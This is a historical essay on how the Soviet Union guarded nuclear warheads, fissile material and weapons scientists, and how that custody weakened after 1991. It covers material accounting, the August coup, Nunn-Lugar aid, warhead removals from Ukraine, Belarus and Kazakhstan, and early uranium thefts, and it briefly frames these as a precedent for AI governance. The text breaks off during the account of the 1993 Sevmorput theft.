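# The Soviet collapse, the custody of nuclear materials and weapons scientists, and what the precedent says about AI

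## How the Soviet Union guarded its nuclear weapons, materials and experts

For more than forty years, the Soviet government kept close control of its nuclear warheads, the material inside them and the people who knew how to build them. Much of that control weakened within months of the country's dissolution in December 1991. People concerned with AI study the episode because oversight of AI could weaken in a similar way if a responsible government or company ran out of money or authority. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and sorted them under the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules, with no heading for the breakdown of a control system that already worked.

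Fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), makes a nuclear explosion possible. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235; weapons typically use about 90 percent. On the AI side, model weights are the numbers, stored as files, that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Compute means the specialized chips, and the data centres housing them, that developers use to train and run models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that releasing model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel, since anyone who obtains them can skip the costly training.

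### The size of the stockpile

Bukharin, Cochran and Norris assumed a Soviet arsenal of 30,000 warheads in 1990 in *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (1999). When the Soviet Union collapsed, 3,429 of its strategic (long-range) warheads were outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

The material was a larger problem than the warheads, because so little of it makes a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency's conventional figures are 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Energy Department has suggested that less may be enough. As metal, 25 kilograms of uranium fills a little more than a litre. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a study by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, put Soviet production at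 up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU and 200 tonnes of plutonium. At 25 and 8 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for up to 48,000 HEU bombs and 25,000 plutonium bombs.

Later work has left the uranium figure roughly unchanged. In *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, Podvig (2011) reconstructed the output of the enrichment plants and estimated it at 1,250 tonnes of 90 percent HEU, give or take 120 tonnes, excluding most of the uranium made for naval and research reactors. He put weapon-grade plutonium at about 145 tonnes. The margin of error on the uranium alone is equal to 4,800 bombs. It reflects the limits of what outsiders can calculate and does not mean that any uranium is missing. For comparison, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimated in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the whole world's stock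 of unirradiated HEU was about 1,240 tonnes at the start of 2025.

Bukharin (1998), in *Securing Russia's HEU Stocks*, estimated that more than half of the HEU went into weapons under the Defence Ministry. Much of the rest was held at 80 to 100 laboratories, fuel plants, naval stores and weapons factories, and one American official told GAO that there might be 35 more. HEU is also hard to guard. It is only weakly radioactive, so workers can handle it directly and radiation detectors at a gate can miss it. One or two people can carry a container of it. Bukharin judged that a less skilled bomb maker would probably choose HEU, partly because, unlike plutonium, it works in the simple "gun-type" design.

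### How a nuclear control system works

Custody of nuclear material means knowing what exists, where it is and who can reach it, and being able to stop people from taking it. The threat may come from outsiders who break in, from insiders, or from both working together. An insider is a person with authorized access who steals, leaks or helps a thief. GAO divided the defences into protection, control and accounting, which overlap.

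Protection keeps outsiders away from the material and stops insiders from carrying it off. It includes fences with sensors and cameras, armed guards, a response force, radiation monitors at the exits, and background checks on staff. Control covers how people handle the material inside the site. Managers store it in sealed containers and vaults, make named custodians responsible for it, and may require at least two authorized people to be present when anyone touches it. Accounting records how much material each area holds and what has moved in or out.

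The main tool of accounting is the material balance. Staff draw a boundary around an area, such as a vault or a processing line, and at regular intervals they calculate:

inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Staff have to count and measure the closing stock rather than take the figure from the ledger. Suppose a workshop starts the month with 500 kilograms of HEU, receives 100 and ships 95. It should then hold 505. If staff measure 503, two kilograms are unaccounted for.

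Such a gap does not prove theft, because scales err and uranium collects in pipes and leaves in scrap and waste. Staff therefore check the records for mistakes, compare the gap with the normal error of their instruments, and track the gaps from one period to the next. Tracking catches a thief who takes a little at a time, because random errors fall on both sides of zero, while a theft of 30 grams a week pushes every balance in the same direction.

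The method works best on countable items, such as cans or fuel rods in a store. It works less well where a plant melts, grinds or dissolves material in bulk. Bukharin explained that the uncertainty there grows in proportion to the amount processed. A measurement error of 0.1 percent is 100 grams on a line that handles 100 kilograms, and 10 kilograms on a line that handles ten tonnes. Plants deal with this by dividing the line into small units and balancing the accounts for each one separately. In the mid-1990s American sites could update their accounts within 24 hours, and some within four.

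### Control over people

The Soviet government put its effort into secrecy, fences and guards. The core of its weapons complex was ten closed cities, each built around a weapons facility and left off public maps. Officials gave each city a code name that combined the name of an open town some distance away with a postal number, so the warhead design centre at Sarov became Arzamas-16. They did not acknowledge that the cities existed until 1992. Bukharin and colleagues described double fences around each city, guarded by Interior Ministry troops, and further double or triple fences around the nuclear plants inside.

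The most detailed account of daily practice is U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (1994), a secret cable that the State Department later partly declassified. Some cities enclosed hundreds of square miles and had their own farms, food plants, schools and hospitals, so residents had few reasons to deal with the outside world. In Soviet times, most truck drivers bringing supplies either unloaded at the boundary or handed their trucks over to drivers who worked only inside.

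State security officers helped manage the Soviet nuclear program from the beginning. Lavrenti Beria, head of the NKVD, the security service that later became the KGB, oversaw the program in its first years. CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel* records that state security generals took key posts at the institutes and plants. The KGB screened employees intensively and kept watching them afterwards. Sites generally followed a three-person rule, which required two employees and at least one member of the security services to be in the room when material was handled. American practice called for two authorized people, while the Soviet rule added a witness from outside the plant's staff, which made collusion harder.

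Secrecy inside the plants also helped protect the plutonium. At the reactors in Tomsk-7 and Krasnoyarsk-26, one team loaded and unloaded the fuel, a second ran the reactor and a third processed the spent fuel. No team knew enough to work out how much plutonium the process should yield. The security service did, and the workers knew that it could compare the expected quantity with the amount recovered. U.S. Embassy Moscow pieced this together from talks with present and former employees. This was a real accounting check, which complicates any claim that the Soviet system never counted its nuclear material. But the security service controlled the check, which was useful partly because workers feared being caught.

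The fear was well founded. In 1994, scientists in the closed cities were only beginning to mention colleagues who had disappeared, sometimes with their whole families. A thief would also have had trouble finding a buyer, since the borders were shut and the country had no black market in nuclear material. The system's designers expected American spies and saboteurs, so they built defences more against foreign conspiracies than against theft by workers in debt.

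Russian experts told the embassy that these arrangements had worked almost flawlessly for over 40 years. They may well be right, since a thief would have risked a lot for little gain, but the accounting records were too weak to prove it.

### Accounts kept for the production plan

Soviet plants kept accounts of nuclear material to monitor output. American laboratory officials told GAO that the plants tracked finished products closely because they had quotas to meet, but paid much less attention to gains and losses during production. Clerks kept the records on paper and had to go through hundreds of sheets by hand to find out whether anything was missing. Plants recorded a standard estimate of the material lost in pipes and equipment instead of measuring it, as a material balance requires.

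That habit undermines the calculation. If a plant writes off 3 percent of its uranium as a standard loss but really loses 2 percent, the other 1 percent is missing from the ledgers, and anyone could remove it without creating a discrepancy. According to the same laboratory officials, some managers may also have kept material off the books to cover a shortfall when the plant missed its quota. Nobody has a figure for how much they kept.

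There was no complete count that could have exposed such reserves. A Russian laboratory official told GAO that the Soviet Union had not carried out comprehensive physical inventories at its nuclear sites, and an official of the Russian nuclear regulator called the inherited safeguards less than comprehensive. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow found that sites sometimes took inventories but could not reconcile them with the piles of shipping and receiving papers. A visitor from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, surveyed six Russian organizations. Each claimed to have an accounting system, but every system was different, and his delegation concluded that Russia had no nuclear accounting system at all.

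What auditors saw supports most of that verdict, although it sounds too harsh beside the reactor check described above. When GAO staff visited a research institute in Obninsk in March 1995, its employees were still counting between 70,000 and 80,000 small fuel disks containing uranium and plutonium, and could not give an exact number. Officials in Kazakhstan came across HEU from an abandoned naval reactor project, enough for more than two dozen weapons, only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

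The US Energy Department acknowledged that the early American program had kept its accounts of nuclear material much as the Soviet Union did. American plants later adopted computers and measured balances. Soviet plants had less reason to change while the police controlled the workforce.

### Warheads and their military guardians

Once finished warheads left the factories, they passed into the separate custody of the Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, a force of about 40,000 by the late 1990s. The Directorate guarded them in storage and in transit, and posted representatives at the production plants to check the warheads' quality. *12th Main Directorate*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, calls it effectively invisible to the public in the Soviet period. Under standard procedure, its troops stayed in charge of bombs carried by aircraft until a crew was ready to take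 off.

A warhead is easier to keep track of than uranium powder because it is a large, distinct object, whereas powder can be lost in pipes. American officials believed that the Defence Ministry controlled its weapons better than civilian bodies controlled loose material. That belief deserves some caution, because neither GAO nor the embassy examined warhead security. The greater difficulty with warheads was that they were widely dispersed. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said in December 1990 that short-range, or tactical, weapons were deployed in practically all the Soviet republics, a remark recorded in a document held by FAS. Handler (1999) noted in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* that many small stores are harder to guard, and their contents harder to count, than a few large ones.

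### A privileged and confined workforce

By the late 1980s the nuclear complex, including civilian power, employed over a million people at some 150 institutes and plants. In the late 1990s about 750,000 people lived in the ten closed cities. By Soviet standards, the state had kept these cities well supplied with food and consumer goods, and nuclear work carried prestige.

In return, the residents gave up most of their freedom of movement. Until the second half of the 1980s, the fences kept them in as much as they kept strangers out. Very few could travel even within Russia, and when one member of a family received permission, the others had to stay behind. Some residents under 40 told U.S. Embassy Moscow that they had been born in their city and had never left it until a few years earlier. Outstanding students might go to Moscow for a degree, but many others finished their education inside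 the fence. This confinement protected expertise as well as uranium, because a weapons designer who could not leave, and whose family the security services also watched, had little chance to sell what he knew.

### Dependence on the police and the payroll

The Soviet system relied much more on controlling people than on counting material. U.S. Embassy Moscow reasoned that the threat of terror was so constant that the security forces had no pressing need for technical measures against a single dishonest worker. Few sites had radiation monitors at their exits, and an insider could remove and replace the wax-and-wire seals on containers unnoticed.

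The arrangement worked while the Soviet state was stable, but its seemingly separate safeguards all depended on that state and could fail together. Surveillance relied on a security service that people feared, and the closed borders relied on a government able to police them. The workforce's loyalty rested partly on wages and well-stocked shops, which came from the same central budget. In the mid-1990s, an official at one major weapons site told GAO that employees had gone months without pay and that the danger from insiders had grown. By then, police had already made the first seizures of stolen material.

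Better inventory records would have given the new governments, and the Western programs that later paid for repairs, a baseline for detecting losses, although they would not have covered salaries or physically prevented theft. Russia and six other new states instead inherited hundreds of tonnes of weapon-usable material, and neither their own officials nor the Americans knew exactly how much there was or where all of it was.

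## Warheads in four new states, 1991 to 1996

Western governments began worrying about the warheads while the Soviet Union still existed, before they worried about loose nuclear material. In August 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had the authority to order a Soviet nuclear strike, was cut off from his command system for three days.

### The August 1991 coup

On 18 August 1991, senior officials opposed to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined the Soviet president to his holiday house at Foros, in Crimea, and tried to take over the government. In a guesthouse about 100 metres away, a team of officers kept his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal through which he could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. At 4:32 that afternoon the KGB, which ran the officers' telephone and television lines, cut them.

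*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates the officers' testimony from a book by the plotters' prosecutors. When the senior officer on watch asked a KGB general what was going on, the general told him it was none of his business. The next morning, a duty officer in Moscow said a rock slide had broken the cable. That evening the team flew home with the terminal, whose memory was now blank.

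The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, also had briefcases. De Andreis and Calogero (1995), in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, describe the intended procedure. The president and the minister each sent half of a code, a device checked and joined the halves, and the chief of the General Staff added his part. The combined code authorized the commanders of the strategic forces to launch. Missile crews then needed separate enabling codes from their superiors to unlock the weapons. The crew of a land-based missile had to enter a 12-digit key, and the system locked them out after three wrong attempts.

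Accounts differ on whether anyone could have launched nuclear weapons during the coup. The colonel whose unit served the president's briefcase terminal testified that the whole command system stopped working without it. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, the chief prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that the generals had controlled the forces all along and that the briefcase was not essential. The head of the Soviet defence industry commission also believed that the General Staff could retaliate without the president.

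Moiseyev later said that he had made all three briefcases useless by changing the codes. In Tsypkin's account, operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases, and the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters. De Andreis and Calogero, however, raise the possibility that Moiseyev had access to all three briefcases for a day or two. It is also unclear whether he supported the coup. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he had, then printed a correction saying that nobody had established this.

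Most of this evidence comes from officers who, after the coup failed, had good reason to show that they had behaved responsibly. It still supports Tsypkin's conclusion that the weakness was political. The technical locks made it very hard for one faction to fire a missile. But the KGB, which had kept nuclear workers in line for forty years, could still remove the president from the chain of command, and General Staff officers went along with it out of habit.

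### The Bush and Gorbachev withdrawals

Short-range weapons were the more urgent problem that autumn. They made up about 15,000 of the 27,000 weapons in active Soviet service. They were smaller than strategic warheads, and some of the older ones had unreliable locks or none.

Between 1989 and August 1991, the Soviet military withdrew about 3,000 warheads from Eastern Europe. It had probably also emptied its depots in Armenia and Azerbaijan before the coup because of the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. Soviet officials insisted in public that they could not lose control of a warhead, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in private they were taking the threat seriously and preparing against it. After the Baltic states became independent, the army apparently removed its nuclear weapons from there too, which left ten of the 15 republics with nuclear arms.

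On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships, and he invited Gorbachev to do the same. On 5 October, Gorbachev matched each step and also promised to move the nuclear warheads of anti-aircraft missiles to central bases. Acting without a treaty saved years of negotiation, but it left neither side able to inspect what the other had done. The exchange gave the Soviet army a political reason to collect its most portable nuclear weapons just as the republics were breaking away.

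### The dissolution of the Soviet Union

Ukrainians voted for independence on 1 December 1991. A week later Russia, Ukraine and Belarus founded the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association that eight more republics joined at Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, on 21 December. Gorbachev resigned and gave up the nuclear briefcase on 25 December, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, received the launch codes.

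Strategic weapons were now in four countries. According to Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011), Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles built to hit the United States, 44 heavy bombers and some 1,900 strategic warheads, more warheads than Britain, France and China had together. The table combines his figures for Ukraine with those of De Andreis and Calogero for Belarus and Kazakhstan.

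| State | Intercontinental missiles | Heavy bombers | Strategic warheads (approximate) | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 | 44 | 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | 40 | 1,410 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 | 0 | 81 | November 1996 |

The total of about 3,390 is close to the CIA's September 1991 count of 3,429. American intelligence therefore had a good idea of where the strategic warheads were, which it never had for the uranium and plutonium.

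### The Nunn-Lugar law

In November 1991 Carter, Miller and colleagues at Harvard University published *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, the study that did most to shape the American response. They accepted that the designers of the Soviet control system had planned for madness, terrorism and perhaps a small mutiny, but did not believe that anyone had planned for revolution, secession and civil chaos. How the system normally worked was therefore a poor guide to how it would work "amidst the disintegration of the social system in which it is embedded".

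That autumn Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, tried to move $1 billion of defence money into aid for the Soviet Union. They gave up in November because few of their colleagues wanted to vote for foreign aid during a recession. Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, then proposed a narrower bill about weapons. Ashton Carter, one of the Harvard group, briefed senators on the study's findings, and the Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 8.

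Bush signed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act on 12 December 1991. The law allowed the Defense Department to transfer up to $400 million to help move, store and destroy Soviet weapons, according to *The Nunn-Lugar program*, an article on the program's early years. Congress added no new money, so the department had to take the money from elsewhere in its budget.

Three days later, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, gave the best-known estimate of the danger. He said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 weapons and kept control of 99 percent of them, as many as 250 could still escape. This was an illustration, since Cheney had no evidence for the 99 percent, though Blanton and Savranskaya (2016) treat it as a prediction in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*. The example still shows how little room for error such a large stockpile left.

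Spending the money in Russia required Russian consent, and some Russian officials were wary. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russia's weapons in order to bring them under American control, though he also thought some agreements could benefit both sides. Bush and Yeltsin signed the general agreement on 17 June 1992.

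The United States first supplied armoured blankets to shield warheads from bullets and fragments in transit, equipment to make Russian rail cars safer, and containers for the fissile material from dismantled warheads. It later paid for the cranes, cutting tools and contractors' time needed to destroy missiles, silos and bombers. A memo from October 1996 covers $5,000 for a lunch, a dinner and souvenirs to mark the destruction of a missile and its silo in western Ukraine.

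### The short-range weapons go home

At Alma-Ata, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed that all short-range weapons would be in Russia by 1 July 1992. By early March the army had cleared every republic except Ukraine, where it was about halfway through. Ukraine then suspended the shipments, complaining that it had no assurance Russia would dismantle the warheads. James Baker, the US secretary of state, pressed Kyiv to resume, and in mid-April it did. The last short-range weapons left Ukraine in early May, almost two months ahead of schedule.

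The weapons also left about six weeks before Bush and Yeltsin signed the agreement on American aid. The Russian military used its own trains and troops to move several thousand of the world's most portable nuclear weapons. At this stage the United States contributed through diplomacy: the September initiative, Baker's visits to the four capitals in December, and his pressure on Ukraine in the spring.

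### Possession and launch authority in Ukraine

The strategic weapons took longer to remove because their removal depended on treaties. In Lisbon on 23 May 1992, the four states joined the United States as parties to START I, the 1991 treaty reducing strategic arms. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Russia refused to bring START I into force until all three had joined that treaty, which gave each of them some bargaining power.

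Ukraine had the most warheads outside Russia. In April 1993 it absorbed the troops who operated the missiles into its armed forces. It paid them, and by early 1994 about two-thirds had reportedly sworn loyalty to Kyiv. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not order a launch. The leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had asked for a technical veto over the weapons on their soil and did not get one, although they could have blocked a launch by crude means, such as parking a truck on a silo lid.

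Could Ukraine have acquired that ability in time? De Andreis and Calogero went through the hardware and found obstacles at almost every step:

- Ukraine had built the newer SS-24 missiles and could maintain them, but their locks and targeting programs came from Russia, and they could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 kilometres.
- The older SS-19s could reach nearer targets and had largely Ukrainian-made locks, but Russia had built them, and Ukraine could not properly maintain missiles that ran on toxic liquid fuel.
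- Aiming either type at Russia would probably have required satellite mapping data that Ukraine lacked.
- The bombers' cruise missiles had simpler locks, but technicians had removed their target and guidance data.

A determined government might have turned some of the warheads into bombs for ordinary aircraft. De Andreis and Calogero thought this would be a roundabout route for a country that already had most of what it needed to build such bombs from scratch. The warheads were also aging. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian missile official, wrote in September 1994 that Russian warheads had a permitted service life of 12 years and that some of those in Ukraine were close to it. He suggested that Russia stop asking for them and wait until Ukraine offered to pay for their removal. Kataev was hardly neutral, but the arsenal would deteriorate without Russian maintenance.

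The warheads were still dangerous, because they contained fissile material and Ukraine had skilled engineers and time to work on the locks. Yeltsin took the risk seriously enough to tell Baker in January 1992 that Russia was considering secretly disabling the missiles in all three states by swapping a small component during routine maintenance.

### Ukraine's bargain

According to Pifer, the Ukrainian government wanted four things settled before it gave up the weapons: its security afterwards, the commercial value of the HEU in the warheads, the cost of destroying missiles and silos while its economy was shrinking, and the conditions under which all this would happen. Talks with Russia alone failed. The two presidents reached a deal in September 1993 at Massandra, in Crimea, but it collapsed almost at once. When the Ukrainian parliament ratified START I in November, it attached 13 conditions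 and set aside Ukraine's promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly.

American policy had contributed to the deadlock. For two years Washington talked to Kyiv about little except warheads, which Pifer thinks may have made some Ukrainians see the weapons as a more valuable bargaining chip. Washington had also made aid conditional on disarmament. The Clinton administration changed course in the second half of 1993, and in October it signed its first Nunn-Lugar agreements with Ukraine, before Ukraine's parliament had ratified anything.

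The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia, where Ukrainian monitors would watch them being dismantled. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations as payment for the warheads' HEU, worth an estimated $1 billion. Russia delivered the fuel as Ukraine shipped the warheads, because Ukraine did not want to hand them all over before being paid. By late 1994 Ukraine had shipped 360 warheads and received 100 tonnes of fuel, and the United States had advanced Russia $60 million to get the exchange started. Russia also reportedly cancelled some of Ukraine's energy debt to compensate for the short-range weapons that had left Ukraine in 1992. In March 1994 President Bill Clinton doubled American aid to $700 million, half for dismantling weapons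 and half for economic reform.

Security was the hardest of the four questions and got the weakest answer. When Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Budapest on 5 December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum of assurances about its independence and borders. De Andreis and Calogero noted at the time that the assurances added nothing in particular to what the three had already promised other states under existing agreements. The memorandum did not commit any of them to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

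Those events have revived a 1993 debate in which the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued for a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent and Steven Miller, one of the Harvard group, argued against it. Mearsheimer's worry about Russia has held up well. But Ukraine would have needed years of further work to turn the missiles on its territory in 1991 into a deterrent, and it would have had to defy both Moscow and Washington when it badly needed Russian fuel and American money.

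### The last strategic warheads

Kazakhstan was the first to finish sending its warheads to Russia. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, had wavered in early 1992 but accepted non-nuclear status by May. By June 1994 all 40 bombers and their roughly 370 cruise missiles were in Russia, and the last missile warheads followed in April 1995. Kazakhstan shared Russia's concerns about its southern and eastern neighbours. It also wanted American investment in its oil industry, and it asked for $1 billion for its uranium.

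The last warheads left Ukraine by 1 June 1996. Belarus had seemed the easiest case because its 81 single-warhead missiles were on mobile launchers and most of its politicians wanted closer ties with Moscow. It had moved 45 of the missiles by late 1994 and promised to finish in 1995, but President Alexander Lukashenko talked of keeping the rest, and they did not leave until November 1996. Even then, no Western or Russian government seriously expected Belarus to defy Moscow over them.

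### Why warheads fared better than loose material

Warheads were easier to count and trace than uranium powder. General Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, said in December 1991 that every Soviet warhead had a serial number, which inspectors could use to track it from the factory to dismantling. The bulk uranium plants had no equivalent way to track their material, and their losses went unmeasured.

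The Directorate also survived. Most of the troops who guarded stored warheads in 1990 were still doing so in 1992, under the same officers and rules, and they already had the trains and procedures for moving the warheads. Dozens of civilian institutes, each with its own budget crisis, held the loose nuclear material. The state paid the warhead guards badly too, but they belonged to an organization with one task and a clear chain of command.

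The governments also agreed on where the warheads should go. The United States and Russia both wanted a single nuclear successor to the Soviet Union. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan argued more about timing and what they would get in return than about the destination. Nobody had a comparable plan for the uranium at a research institute, which its owners regarded as an asset and meant to keep.

Consolidation inside Russia was limited. In 1994 the US Defense Department believed Russia's nuclear forces were spread over more than 100 sites, while American weapons occupied about a dozen. When war broke out in Chechnya that December, the Russian army ran its operations from Mozdok, a town that also had a base for nuclear bombers. The United States later paid for better fences at many of the depots.

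### Lebed's missing suitcase bombs

The most alarming claim of lost weapons came from Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council in 1996. In May 1997 he told visiting members of the US Congress that the Soviet Union had made 132 portable nuclear weapons and that 84 were missing. In a television interview that September he said that more than 100 "suitcase" bombs were missing. The New York Review of Books reported that Defence Minister Igor Sergeyev replied that the arsenal was under firm control, and that General Igor Volynkin, who headed the department responsible for nuclear security, also contradicted Lebed.

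The denials prove little by themselves, since Volynkin's department would have been to blame for any loss. Outsiders could not check them either. In September 1994 the US deputy defence secretary estimated that Russia had between 6,000 and 13,000 non-strategic warheads, a range so wide that American intelligence would not have noticed the loss of 84.

Lebed's claim is weak too. His number changed within four months, and he had left office well before he made it public. If 84 of 132 weapons were missing, someone had located 48. The 84 might have been stolen, but they might equally have gone to another depot or a dismantling plant during the hurried withdrawals of 1991 and 1992, before the records were updated. Nobody has produced one of the missing weapons or shown that a buyer obtained one. By Kataev's 12-year rule, any weapon that disappeared before the end of 1991 would have passed its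 permitted service life by 2003, although its fissile material would still be dangerous.

The most likely explanation is poor record-keeping rather than theft. Blanton and Savranskaya go further and state that no warhead leaked. Their claim fits everything known so far, but it rests on the word of Russian officers and the fact that nobody has discovered a loss, because no foreign government has ever audited the full Russian inventory.

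### American money and Russian officers

Blanton and Savranskaya give much of the credit for this outcome to the Nunn-Lugar program. They quote William Perry, a former US defence secretary, who believed it bought more security per dollar than any weapons system ever built. They were writing for a reunion of the program's veterans, where Perry received an award. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, called the law behind the program a wasteful and dangerous illusion that had achieved relatively little.

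Soviet and then Russian officers collected the short-range weapons, which a thief could most easily have carried away, before the aid agreement with Russia existed, so Nunn-Lugar money cannot explain why Cheney's 250 warheads did not appear in 1992. The officers had their own reasons to secure the weapons. A Defence Ministry spokesman said before the coup that the military leadership had a stake in keeping warheads out of unauthorized hands because blackmail could follow.

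American money mattered much more for the strategic weapons, especially in Ukraine. Kyiv could not afford to destroy 176 missiles and their silos, and it had refused to disarm on promises alone. Pifer lists American funds among the reasons the deal succeeded, along with fixed summit dates and Washington's willingness to mediate between Kyiv and Moscow, which distrusted each other. The Ukrainian, Kazakh and Belarusian governments also deserve some credit, because each could have physically blocked the removal of the weapons and in the end did not. Without American aid, the warheads in Ukraine would probably have stayed for several more years, ageing in the hands of unpaid crews while Kyiv and Moscow argued over who would pay.

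## Thefts of uranium and plutonium from 1992 on

The institutes and plants that held loose uranium and plutonium had no equivalent of the 12th Main Directorate. Within five months of the Soviet Union's dissolution, an employee at one of these sites was carrying weapon-grade uranium home in his pocket. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, listed 18 significant incidents in the newly independent states (NIS) up to 2001. Their list includes some doubtful cases and is surely incomplete.

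### How security at the sites decayed

Workers' wages first lost their value and then began to arrive late. Leonid Smirnov, the thief just mentioned, said in Frontline's *Loose Nukes* (1996), an American television documentary, that he had lived from one paycheck to the next until the reforms of 1992 made his money worthless. In 1993 a metalworker at the Elektrostal fuel plant near Moscow stole 115 kilograms of uranium dioxide pellets. He explained that he had three children and had not received his salary, the family's only income, for months.

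Meanwhile, outsiders were gaining access to the closed cities. An official at one major weapons site told GAO that businesspeople and temporary workers now came and went, and that the institutes had no background information on them. He said nobody had stolen nuclear material there, though thieves had taken platinum and gold.

Guards had little equipment for catching thieves on the way out. Alexander Mytsykov, an aide to Russia's prosecutor general, reviewed the ministry's plants and found that their checkpoints had no radiation detectors and relied on random searches. Mytsykov (1995) recounts in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* that when testers at a warhead plant in Arzamas-16 tried to carry material past the sentries, the sentries let through one person in every two or three. GAO's auditors entered a building at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow without showing identification, though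 it held several hundred kilograms of weapon-usable material and its only guard was unarmed.

The plants' old accounting habits made theft easier. The Mayak plant in the Urals treated a loss of between 0.08 and 0.85 percent as normal, so it could write off 8 to 85 kilograms for every ten tonnes it processed. The Obninsk reactor building held almost eight tonnes of weapon-usable material in uncounted fuel disks, an average of roughly 100 grams a disk. About 80 plutonium disks would therefore contain the eight kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts as enough for a bomb. Gennady Pshakin, who coordinated safeguards at the institute, told Frontline that holes led straight from the material-handling area to the outside.

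The financial crisis of 1998 made matters worse, even at sites that had received new equipment. Bunn (1998), in *Loose Nukes Fears*, collected reports from that autumn:

- Interior Ministry guards left their posts to look for food, and others would not patrol because they had no winter uniforms.
- Some sites lost their alarms, cameras and exit monitors when power companies cut off their electricity over unpaid bills.
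- Guards elsewhere switched off alarms, or cut the cables, because false alarms annoyed them.
- The Kurchatov Institute left 100 kilograms of HEU with no guard at all, because it could not afford the salary of $200 a month.

These anecdotes come mostly from newspapers and conference papers, and they do not show how common such lapses were. But they cover many different sites, and American intelligence found similar problems in the better-protected military system. According to the Director of Central Intelligence's *Annual Report to Congress* (2002) on Russian nuclear security, the 12th Main Directorate closed a warhead storage site in 1997 because its workers were on hunger strike.

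### Podolsk, 1992

Smirnov had worked for about 25 years at Luch, a plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, that developed reactors for spacecraft. He knew the production process and how the plant recorded its losses. After reading a newspaper article about the supposed street value of uranium, he decided to steal some.

Between May and September 1992 he repeatedly waited for his colleagues to go out to smoke, poured a little 90 percent HEU into a vial and walked out with it. Nobody searched his bag. He kept the powder in a lead container on his balcony until he had about 1.5 kilograms. Each theft was small enough to pass as ordinary process loss, and the plant's books never showed a shortage.

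Sources disagree on the size of each theft. Frontline's *Podolsk, Russia* gives about 50 grams, Mytsykov gives 50 to 70, and Zaitseva and Hand's *Nuclear Smuggling Chains* (2003) gives 25 to 30. GAO heard that the thief made 20 to 25 trips, which would mean 60 to 75 grams per trip, closest to Mytsykov's figure.

On 9 October Smirnov set off for Moscow with the uranium. He had no buyer, and planned to walk around the city dropping hints at company offices. At Podolsk station he met some friends whom the police suspected of an unrelated crime, and officers arrested the whole group. He told investigators that he had wanted a new refrigerator and stove. The court gave him three years' probation.

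The case is the clearest example of how tolerated losses could hide a theft. Workers at a plant in Glazov stole low-enriched uranium in much the same way that year, though it cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. They set aside 4 percent of the permitted loss each month. Managers took an inventory only after security officers had seized some of the uranium, and found about 300 kilograms missing.

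### Sevmorput, 1993

Naval fuel stores were as vulnerable to theft as the laboratories. One night in November 1993, a Russian naval officer stole about 4.5 kilograms of uranium, in fuel rods for submarine reactors, from the Sevmorput shipyard in Murmansk. His brother had told him the store was poorly guarded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*. The uranium was enriched to 20 percent, the lowest level classed as highly enriched, and contained about 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235.

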